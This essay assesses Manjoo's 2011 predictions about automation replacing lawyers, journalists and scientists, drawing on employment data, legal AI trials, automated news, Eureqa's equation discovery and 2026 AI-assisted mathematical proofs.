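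The invoices weaken Manjoo's e-discovery example. Associates in their first two years billed only 8.5 percent of their time to document review. Clients had been pressing firms for over a decade to send that work abroad or to cheaper contract lawyers, so software was mostly taking over work that had already moved away from associates.

Remus and Levy also noticed that software may not reduce the total time lawyers spend on a lawsuit. A will needs a fixed amount of work, but the effort a company puts into a lawsuit depends on what its opponent does. If software frees ten hours for each side, both may spend them on more arguments.

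### Lawyers' jobs since 2011

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 571,000 lawyers in May 2011 and 731,000 in May 2023, excluding the self-employed. The number rose 28 percent, compared with about 18 percent for all jobs. Lawyers' average pay rose from about $130,000 to $176,000, roughly in line with prices.

New graduates did better too. According to the National Association for Law Placement, about 65 percent of the class of 2011 found jobs that required a law license, compared with more than 80 percent of the class of 2023. The comparison favors the later class, because 2011 was a terrible year to graduate and law schools later admitted fewer students. The 250 largest firms had laid off more than 5,000 lawyers in 2009. But the slump ended, although Manjoo had expected it to deepen.

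In *Rise of the Robot Lawyers?* (2019), Markovic argued that two decades of growth in lawyers' jobs and wages showed no sign that machines were replacing them. That argument has held up. Markovic also expected the more abstract parts of legal work to remain beyond machines for the foreseeable future, but this proved wrong within a few years. In 2023, Katz and colleagues reported that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had passed the bar exam.

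### Experiments with generative AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis. Some law students were given GPT-4, and the graders did not know which ones had used it. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

Newer tools improved the work as well. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent, which looks up legal sources. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students each did two tasks with each tool and two with neither. The tasks included a client email, a contract and an analysis of a complaint. Both tools raised quality, and productivity rose by 50 to 130 percent in five of the six tasks.

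Gains of that size make the 13 percent estimate look low. If output per hour rises by 50 percent, the same work takes a third fewer hours. Large firms in Remus and Levy's data spent about 45 percent of their time on legal analysis, research, drafting and writing, so reducing those hours by a third would cut total hours by about 15 percent. This assumes that experienced lawyers gain as much as students and that firms use the gain to save time rather than to improve their work.

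In a trial with about 100 students, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, AI improved summaries of legal sources by 50 to 70 percent. The students who had used it also did better than the others on the next task, when nobody could use AI. But when everyone used AI to revise a memo, some of the strongest drafts got worse.

The quality of AI's legal answers depends a great deal on the question. A law student's question usually has an answer in a textbook, while the answer to a public defender's may depend on one local ruling. Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) reports that 16 professors wrote answers to 40 questions a contract-law student might ask, then compared them blind with answers from AI. They preferred the AI in 75 percent of comparisons, and flagged 3.5 percent of its answers as harmful to students, compared with 12 percent of their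 colleagues'. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that public defenders in New Jersey put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM and found problems in 66 percent of the answers, including a failure to deal with legal nuance.

Lawyers have also filed court documents containing AI's mistakes. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Checking each citation catches that error, but it doesn't prevent lawyers from filing large numbers of bad arguments. Wilkins (2026), in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, reports that three Florida judges rebuked a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments". Judges still have to read weak arguments, even though lawyers can now produce them with almost no effort.

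### Are people without lawyers better served?

More Americans are going to court without a lawyer. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The self-represented share had long been about 11 percent and reached 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports about 23,000 new self-represented suits a year from 2005 to 2022, then 41,490 in 2025 and 29,323 in 2026 by May.

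Shah and Levy attribute the rise to AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* correctly objects that they cannot prove it, since court records don't show why someone decided to sue. But the increase came in cases that rely on formulaic documents and not in more complex ones, as one would expect if chatbots were writing the papers. Stanford researchers also found signs of AI in over a third of the civil suits filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

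These plaintiffs rarely win. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017. Joshua Levy told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that a win is still "very, very, very rare". *Artificial Access to Justice* finds that complaints showing signs of AI contain more citations than others, but courts are more likely to dismiss them and the cases end earlier. Some of those citations may be worthless. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports that attorneys in the mortgage industry keep finding invented cases and long-debunked arguments in such suits.

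The dismissal rate may be higher because AI writes bad complaints, or because it helps people file weak claims they would otherwise have dropped. In either case, more people go to court and don't get what they asked for.

Federal lawsuits are a poor test of Manjoo's access claim, though, because disputes over mortgages and child support mostly go to state courts, where many people defend themselves. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, note that about three-quarters of the 15 million civil cases filed in state courts each year involve someone who cannot afford a lawyer. In Los Angeles, only 6 percent of people sued over a debt respond. The rest can lose by default after a court attorney spends about four minutes on the file.

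Worledge and colleagues audited 188 of these default judgments and found that the court should have refused 4 percent and reduced the amount in another 10 percent. They then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the evidence in the file. In a trial with 66 law students, it made reviewers 6 percent more accurate and 26 percent faster. A tool like this could protect people who never answer the lawsuit or consult a chatbot. But companies that buy old debts may also use AI to file more suits.

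*Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) cites a field study in which 90 percent of legal aid workers, who serve the poor, said a month with generative AI had made them more productive. This figure reflects their own impressions and doesn't show how many more clients they helped. Software sold directly to the public is also limited by the rule that only licensed lawyers may practice law. Like the rules that protect pharmacists, this rule both shields the public from bad service and keeps out cheap competition.

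### Robottke

For Manjoo's article on his trade, his Slate colleague Chris Wilson built a program to imitate the blogger Jason Kottke, who posted five or six interesting links a day. The program, Robottke, collected links from sites Kottke had linked to and from people he followed on Twitter. It then searched each new page for the topics Kottke used to tag his posts, and ranked pages higher if they contained more of those topics.

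One day its first choice was a video about why a riderless bicycle stays upright, which suited Kottke well. But it also chose a year-old opinion piece on the cost of the Iraq war, an interview with the filmmaker Michael Moore and a page of traffic statistics for another blog. Tags show what a page is about, but not whether it is new, too political for Kottke's taste or worth reading.

Manjoo thought Robottke could succeed with more work. The finance blog Abnormal Returns agreed, adding that a program would not burn out as bloggers do. Kottke thought some of its links were good and some were "way off", but he mainly objected that readers valued his comments on the links, and Robottke didn't provide any. A language model can now write comments too, but readers may not want them, since some came for Kottke's opinion in particular.

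Manjoo pointed out that link blogs were already losing readers in 2011 to services such as Reddit and Techmeme. Those services counted what large numbers of people voted for or shared, which was easier than imitating an editor.

### News from templates

In the law article, Manjoo mentions that computers could already write news stories "all by themselves". He was less impressed on Marketplace, where he called the software from Automated Insights "quite rudimentary". It wrote only sports stories, by matching a game's statistics to a database of phrases. Manjoo found the results rote but serviceable and expected them to improve.

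According to Columbia Journalism Review, Reuters had used simple automation to generate headlines on oil data since 2001, because traders wanted the numbers at once. Marais (2012) reported that the chief technology officer of Narrative Science, a rival of Automated Insights, predicted that computers would write more than 90 percent of news within 15 years.

The Associated Press (AP) began automating its reports on company earnings in 2014. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how AP journalists had to decide in advance which figures mattered and how far profits must differ from forecasts to count as a large surprise. Programmers turned these decisions into rules, and the software filled in the sentences. By 2015 it was producing about 3,500 stories a quarter, and editors did not read most of them before publication.

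The AP's managing editor for the project said that errors had fallen from about 7 percent of earnings stories to 1 percent, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016). The remaining mistakes could be absurd. After Netflix split each of its shares into seven in 2015, the software reported that the price had fallen 71 percent that year, a figure a business reporter would have questioned. The shares had more than doubled in value, but the data left out the split.

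Automation raised the AP's output of earnings stories more than tenfold. Most of these were stories nobody had been writing, and many covered small companies the AP would otherwise have ignored. Automation also freed about 20 percent of the business desk's time, and the editors used some of it for longer reporting, including an investigation of stem cell clinics.

### Generative AI and writers' jobs

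Templates need clean, structured data, and most news doesn't come in that form. Generative AI can write from a press release or a transcript, so it can cover far more subjects, but it can also invent facts. The technology site CNET published 77 AI-written articles on personal finance around the end of 2022 and had to correct 41 of them.

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Jenna Russell and colleagues ran a detector on 186,000 articles that some 1,500 newspapers had put online in the summer of 2025. The detector classed about 9 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles, and only five disclosed the use of AI. Detectors make mistakes and can't show how much reporting a journalist did before the software wrote anything. Even so, the share was far below the 90 percent in the Narrative Science forecast,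 which had two years left.

Newsrooms were losing jobs long before this. The Pew Research Center counted 114,000 newsroom employees in 2008 and 85,000 in 2020, with the heaviest losses at newspapers. The timing fits Handel's view that the internet largely caused the losses, since whole newspapers were closing while the AP's software was freeing reporters' time at one desk.

AI could now take more readers from publishers by answering people's questions before they reach a news site. Pew found in 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of Google searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of those that didn't. A publisher can lose its income this way even if no machine could do its reporters' work.

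The clearest evidence that AI has replaced writers concerns freelancers. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing work on a large online marketplace fell by about 30 percent relative to manual-intensive work. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024) that freelancers on the marketplace Upwork in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, including writing, won about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. Much freelance writing consists of short, self-contained pieces such as product descriptions, and clients can switch to a chatbot without laying anyone off.

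## Can computers replace scientists?

AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, far beyond anything Manjoo described in 2011. Most scientists still have their jobs, although young mathematicians are worried about theirs. Manjoo also predicted that people would have to take computers' discoveries on trust, which is only half right in mathematics. A computer can now check that a proof is correct, but people can't learn from the check why the theorem is true.

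### How Eureqa finds equations

The last article in the series, Slate's *The End of Insight* (2011), described a division of labor in which machines did tedious work, such as filling test tubes, and scientists did the thinking. Manjoo's example of a machine that had begun to think was Eureqa, a program by Cornell University computer scientist Hod Lipson and Michael Schmidt, then a graduate student there. Eureqa searches for an equation that describes measurements of a physical system.

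Schmidt and Lipson (2009) explain the method in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. The program first builds random equations from numbers, measured variables and operations such as addition and sine. Nearly all of them are useless, but a few fit the measurements slightly better than the rest. The program keeps those, recombines their parts, makes some random changes and tests the results. It then repeats the cycle, billions of times if necessary.

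Eureqa looks for quantities that stay constant while everything else changes, because many laws of physics have that form. A simple pendulum is a good example. Its angle from the vertical, θ, and its angular speed, ω, change all the time, but without friction its energy stays the same:

energy = ½ml²ω² − mgl·cos θ

Here *m* is the mass of the weight, *l* the length of the rod and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a one-kilogram weight on a one-meter rod starts from rest at 60 degrees. Its speed is zero, so its energy is −9.8 × 0.5, or −4.9 joules. At the bottom of the swing it moves at about 3.13 radians per second, and the formula gives 4.9 − 9.8, which is −4.9 again.

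The difficulty is that infinitely many formulas stay constant for reasons unrelated to the pendulum. For example, sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 at every angle. Other formulas are nearly constant, such as 4.56 + 1/(100 + θ²), whose last term stays close to 0.01.

Schmidt and Lipson ruled these out by requiring a formula to predict how the measured quantities change together. If the energy is constant, a small change in angle must come with a particular change in speed:

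change in ω ÷ change in θ = −g·sin θ ÷ (lω)

The program also calculates this ratio directly from the measurements and scores each formula by how closely the two ratios agree. The formula sin²θ + cos²θ gives no ratio, since it equals 1 at every angle. The nearly constant formula contains the angle but not the speed, so it implies that the angle never changes, but the measurements show that it does.

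For each system, the program produced a list of about ten equations, ranging from short and rough to long and precise, and the researchers chose one. Accuracy usually jumped at a certain length and improved little after that. In all their experiments, the equation at which accuracy jumped was an exact law of physics.

### The double pendulum and the cell

A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from another, and its motion can be chaotic. Eureqa found the equation for the pendulum's energy after about 30 hours on 32 processor cores. When Schmidt and Lipson started it with terms from the equations for simpler systems, the search took seven or eight hours.

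The program's results depended on the data people gave it. From a simple pendulum's positions alone, it produced the equation of a circle. When they added speeds, it found energy laws, and when they added accelerations, it found Newton's second law. When they gave it only data from a double pendulum in fast, chaotic motion, it returned the conservation of angular momentum, which is only roughly true for that motion.

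Physicists already knew all these laws. Manjoo was more impressed by an equation that Eureqa found in data on a bacterial cell from Gürol Süel, a biophysicist in Texas. Schmidt said the equation was elegant and tended to hold in new experiments, but that nobody knew why. According to Cornell Alumni Magazine's *Rise of the Machines*, Lipson and his colleagues spent three years trying to understand it, and Lipson thought he might finally have the answer. A scientist who replied to Manjoo in a blog post, *Computer Scientist*, asked what the equation predicted, and from what. Slate didn't print the equation or say how accurate it was, so readers could not tell how important the discovery was.

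### Two forecasts about science

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, called the situation that Süel's equation seemed to illustrate "the end of insight". He told Slate that for about 350 years, starting with Newton, people had found that nature followed patterns they could understand. But the open problems in economics, genetics and brain science involve billions of interacting parts, which computers can handle much better than people can.

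Manjoo predicted from this that thinking machines would probably put scientists out of work in the long run. He also predicted that people would be left confused about how the world works and would "have to take the computers at their word". Either prediction could come true without the other. Scientists might keep their jobs by running experiments on laws they don't understand, or lose them to machines that explain everything clearly.

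Lipson expected scientists to keep working out what the equations meant. Manjoo replied that Lipson was already trying to make the program explain its results in terms people knew, as a parent might tell a child that an airplane has wings like a bird. Some laws might be too hard even for that, and Lipson said explaining them would be like explaining Shakespeare to a dog. Strogatz gave no date but was sure that scientists would be "put out of business".

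### How much did Eureqa do by itself?

In the University of Houston radio essay *Will Computers Replace Scientists?*, the mathematician Krešimir Josić objected that people had chosen Eureqa's problem, tuned the program and decided which results were interesting. He added that computers are good at finding correlations but bad at finding mechanisms. A program may detect that people with a certain gene often have diabetes but be unable to determine whether the gene causes it.

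*Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2012) made a more technical criticism. In systems with more than two variables, such as the double pendulum, the published scoring rule put measurements on both sides of the comparison. Hillar and Sommer used a few lines of algebra to show that the two sides then always match, so every formula gets a perfect score. They concluded that Schmidt and Lipson had probably used a different rule. The most likely one rewards formulas that obey a consequence of Hamilton's equations, which relate a system's energy to its motion, or, with one sign changed, Newton's second law. If they used that rule, the program had some physics built in.

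The journal *Science* rejected their comment, and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal to an earlier version, Hillar and Sommer (2009). The criticism weakens Manjoo's statement that Eureqa needed no prior knowledge, though it doesn't show that the program's equations were wrong. Even the rule for the simple pendulum reflects a physicist's belief that constant quantities are worth looking for.

Other scientists doubted that the method would go much further. Patrick Langley, who had worked on discovery programs since the early 1980s, told *Communications of the ACM* that a later study with Eureqa's method handled only seven variables, and that the running time could grow exponentially on larger problems. The physicists Elihu Abrahams and Philip Anderson wrote to *Science* that they saw no way for machines to produce a scientific revolution and so establish new physical law.

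Eureqa became a commercial product for analyzing business data. Researchers have since used language models for its original task, as in *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026), which cites Schmidt and Lipson. The largest advance, however, came in mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. He thought it very likely that all the zeros in a certain strip lie on a single line, but did not prove it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI.

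Few people expected an AI-assisted proof so soon. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that one might come in 2050. Mathematicians are also still reading a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as admitting that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An earlier paper on the same function, from August 2026, names Claude as the author and credits it with both the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. Josić's objection therefore still holds in part, since people chose the problems and decided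 that the answers mattered, but they no longer did most of the reasoning.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was one of many major results from around that time. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. A month later, Williams reports, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". On the day of the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes.

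### What a computer check proves

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a small program called the kernel checks every proof. Since the kernel could contain a mistake, Lean's users recommend running separately written checkers too. AI models became good at finding bugs in such checkers during 2026, so Breitner wrote one with a proof that it is reliable.

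The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. They had to establish four things:

- Lean's version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had already vetted the statement, which belongs to Lean's standard library.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it successfully.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
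- Every step is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of these checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, as he notes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers are ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever runs them, and other people ran them too, so the results avoid the weakness of depending entirely on the AI's report.

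To accept that the hypothesis is true, readers need to trust the statement and the checkers, which are far smaller than the proof, but not Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. Manjoo's forecast fails here. It applies better to Süel's cell, because no program can certify that an equation will fit the next experiment.

### Why is the theorem true?

The check gives no understanding of why the theorem is true. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, said after the proof appeared that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that Alpöge's note on the result was four pages long, while an AI-written draft of the proof ran to 250,000 pages of what he called "slop". A version in 76,000 lines of Lean followed on 25 November. It was less than half a percent of the original length, but someone still needs to explain it.

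The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such a text isn't a proof, because a proof must be something people can share and learn from. They admit that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. Their definition captures much of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't change the fact that the hypothesis is now known to be true.

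People can also come to understand an AI's proof after it appears. In October 2026 experts worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University gave another example in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians, in a discussion published as Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*. An AI had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and within about a week people used the ideas in its solution to settle an unrelated problem. These cases are the opposite of the end of insight, because people got new ideas they could use from the AI's work.

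McBurnett reports Tao's argument that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining it well. Current incentives discourage this. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing his best theorem on a slide without writing out the proof. Because he had claimed the result, no one else had an incentive to write it up.

Strogatz, one of the hosts of the July discussion, doubted that explanation would remain human work. He expected AI to solve problems better than people, ask questions that people find interesting, and explain the answers better than the best popular writers. Colleagues had told him that people still have better taste in problems, but he thought this was true "only for the short term". If he is right about explanation, one of his two predictions from 2011 could come true without the other, because mathematicians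 could lose their work to machines and still understand more than they do now.

### Machines in the laboratory

Strogatz also suggested that science may resist AI longer than mathematics. Experiments take time and materials, and no program can check their results as completely as Lean checks a proof.

When Manjoo wrote, a robot called Adam, described by Ross King and colleagues in *The Automation of Science* (2009), was already doing experiments. Biologists knew that yeast produced certain enzymes but not which genes were responsible. Adam chose candidate genes, grew yeast strains that lacked them and compared their growth with normal yeast's. King's team then confirmed the findings by hand. A technician only had to bring supplies and take away waste, but people had built the robot's model of yeast and chosen the question. King later told *Communications of the ACM* that Adam couldn't produce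 a cleverer hypothesis than a person could. He expected that in perhaps 20 years, or by the early 2030s, robots would be able to do almost any experiment in a wet biology lab.

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that a newer robotic system, the A-Lab in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 new target materials in 17 days. Software suggested the recipes and identified the products from X-ray patterns, while robots mixed and heated the powders. Josh Leeman and colleagues reexamined the data in 2024 and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They found that the software had misread many of the patterns and that many of the products were probably known compounds. The robots had done the physical work, which Manjoo thought machines were bad at, but interpreting the results needed experts.

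### Are scientists losing their jobs?

American employment figures do not yet show computers replacing scientists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.1 million people in life, physical and social science occupations in May 2011 and nearly 1.4 million in May 2023, excluding the self-employed. The group grew faster than employment as a whole, even though it includes many laboratory technicians, whose work is easier to automate. But the figures end three years before AI began to solve famous problems.

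More recently, during the July discussion that Quanta Magazine published, a graduate student in the audience said that beginning mathematicians need easy problems to get started and gain confidence, and feared that AI would solve them all first. One student's fear is weak evidence about a whole profession, but OpenAI's October release and the Riemann proof have since given beginners more reason to worry.

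Senior mathematicians share the worry. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), says he fears for his own job but argues that this is no reason to keep problems unsolved. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes a warning that without change there will be "no more math in 50 years".

Beginners have good reason to be more worried than professors. Kontorovich pointed out that an AI that solves one percent of a thousand problems produces ten good papers, which would be an excellent year for a mathematician. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, said advisors used to have students extend a known theorem to a slightly different case, which models can now do. Students still learn from the exercise, but it may no longer lead to a paper that helps them get a job.

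Universities also need mathematicians to teach, and Vakil noted that mathematics is one of the most popular majors at many of them. He was more worried that governments and universities would use AI as a pretext for cutting research money and graduate places, which he said was already happening. Such cuts could end young scientists' careers even in fields where AI cannot yet do their work.
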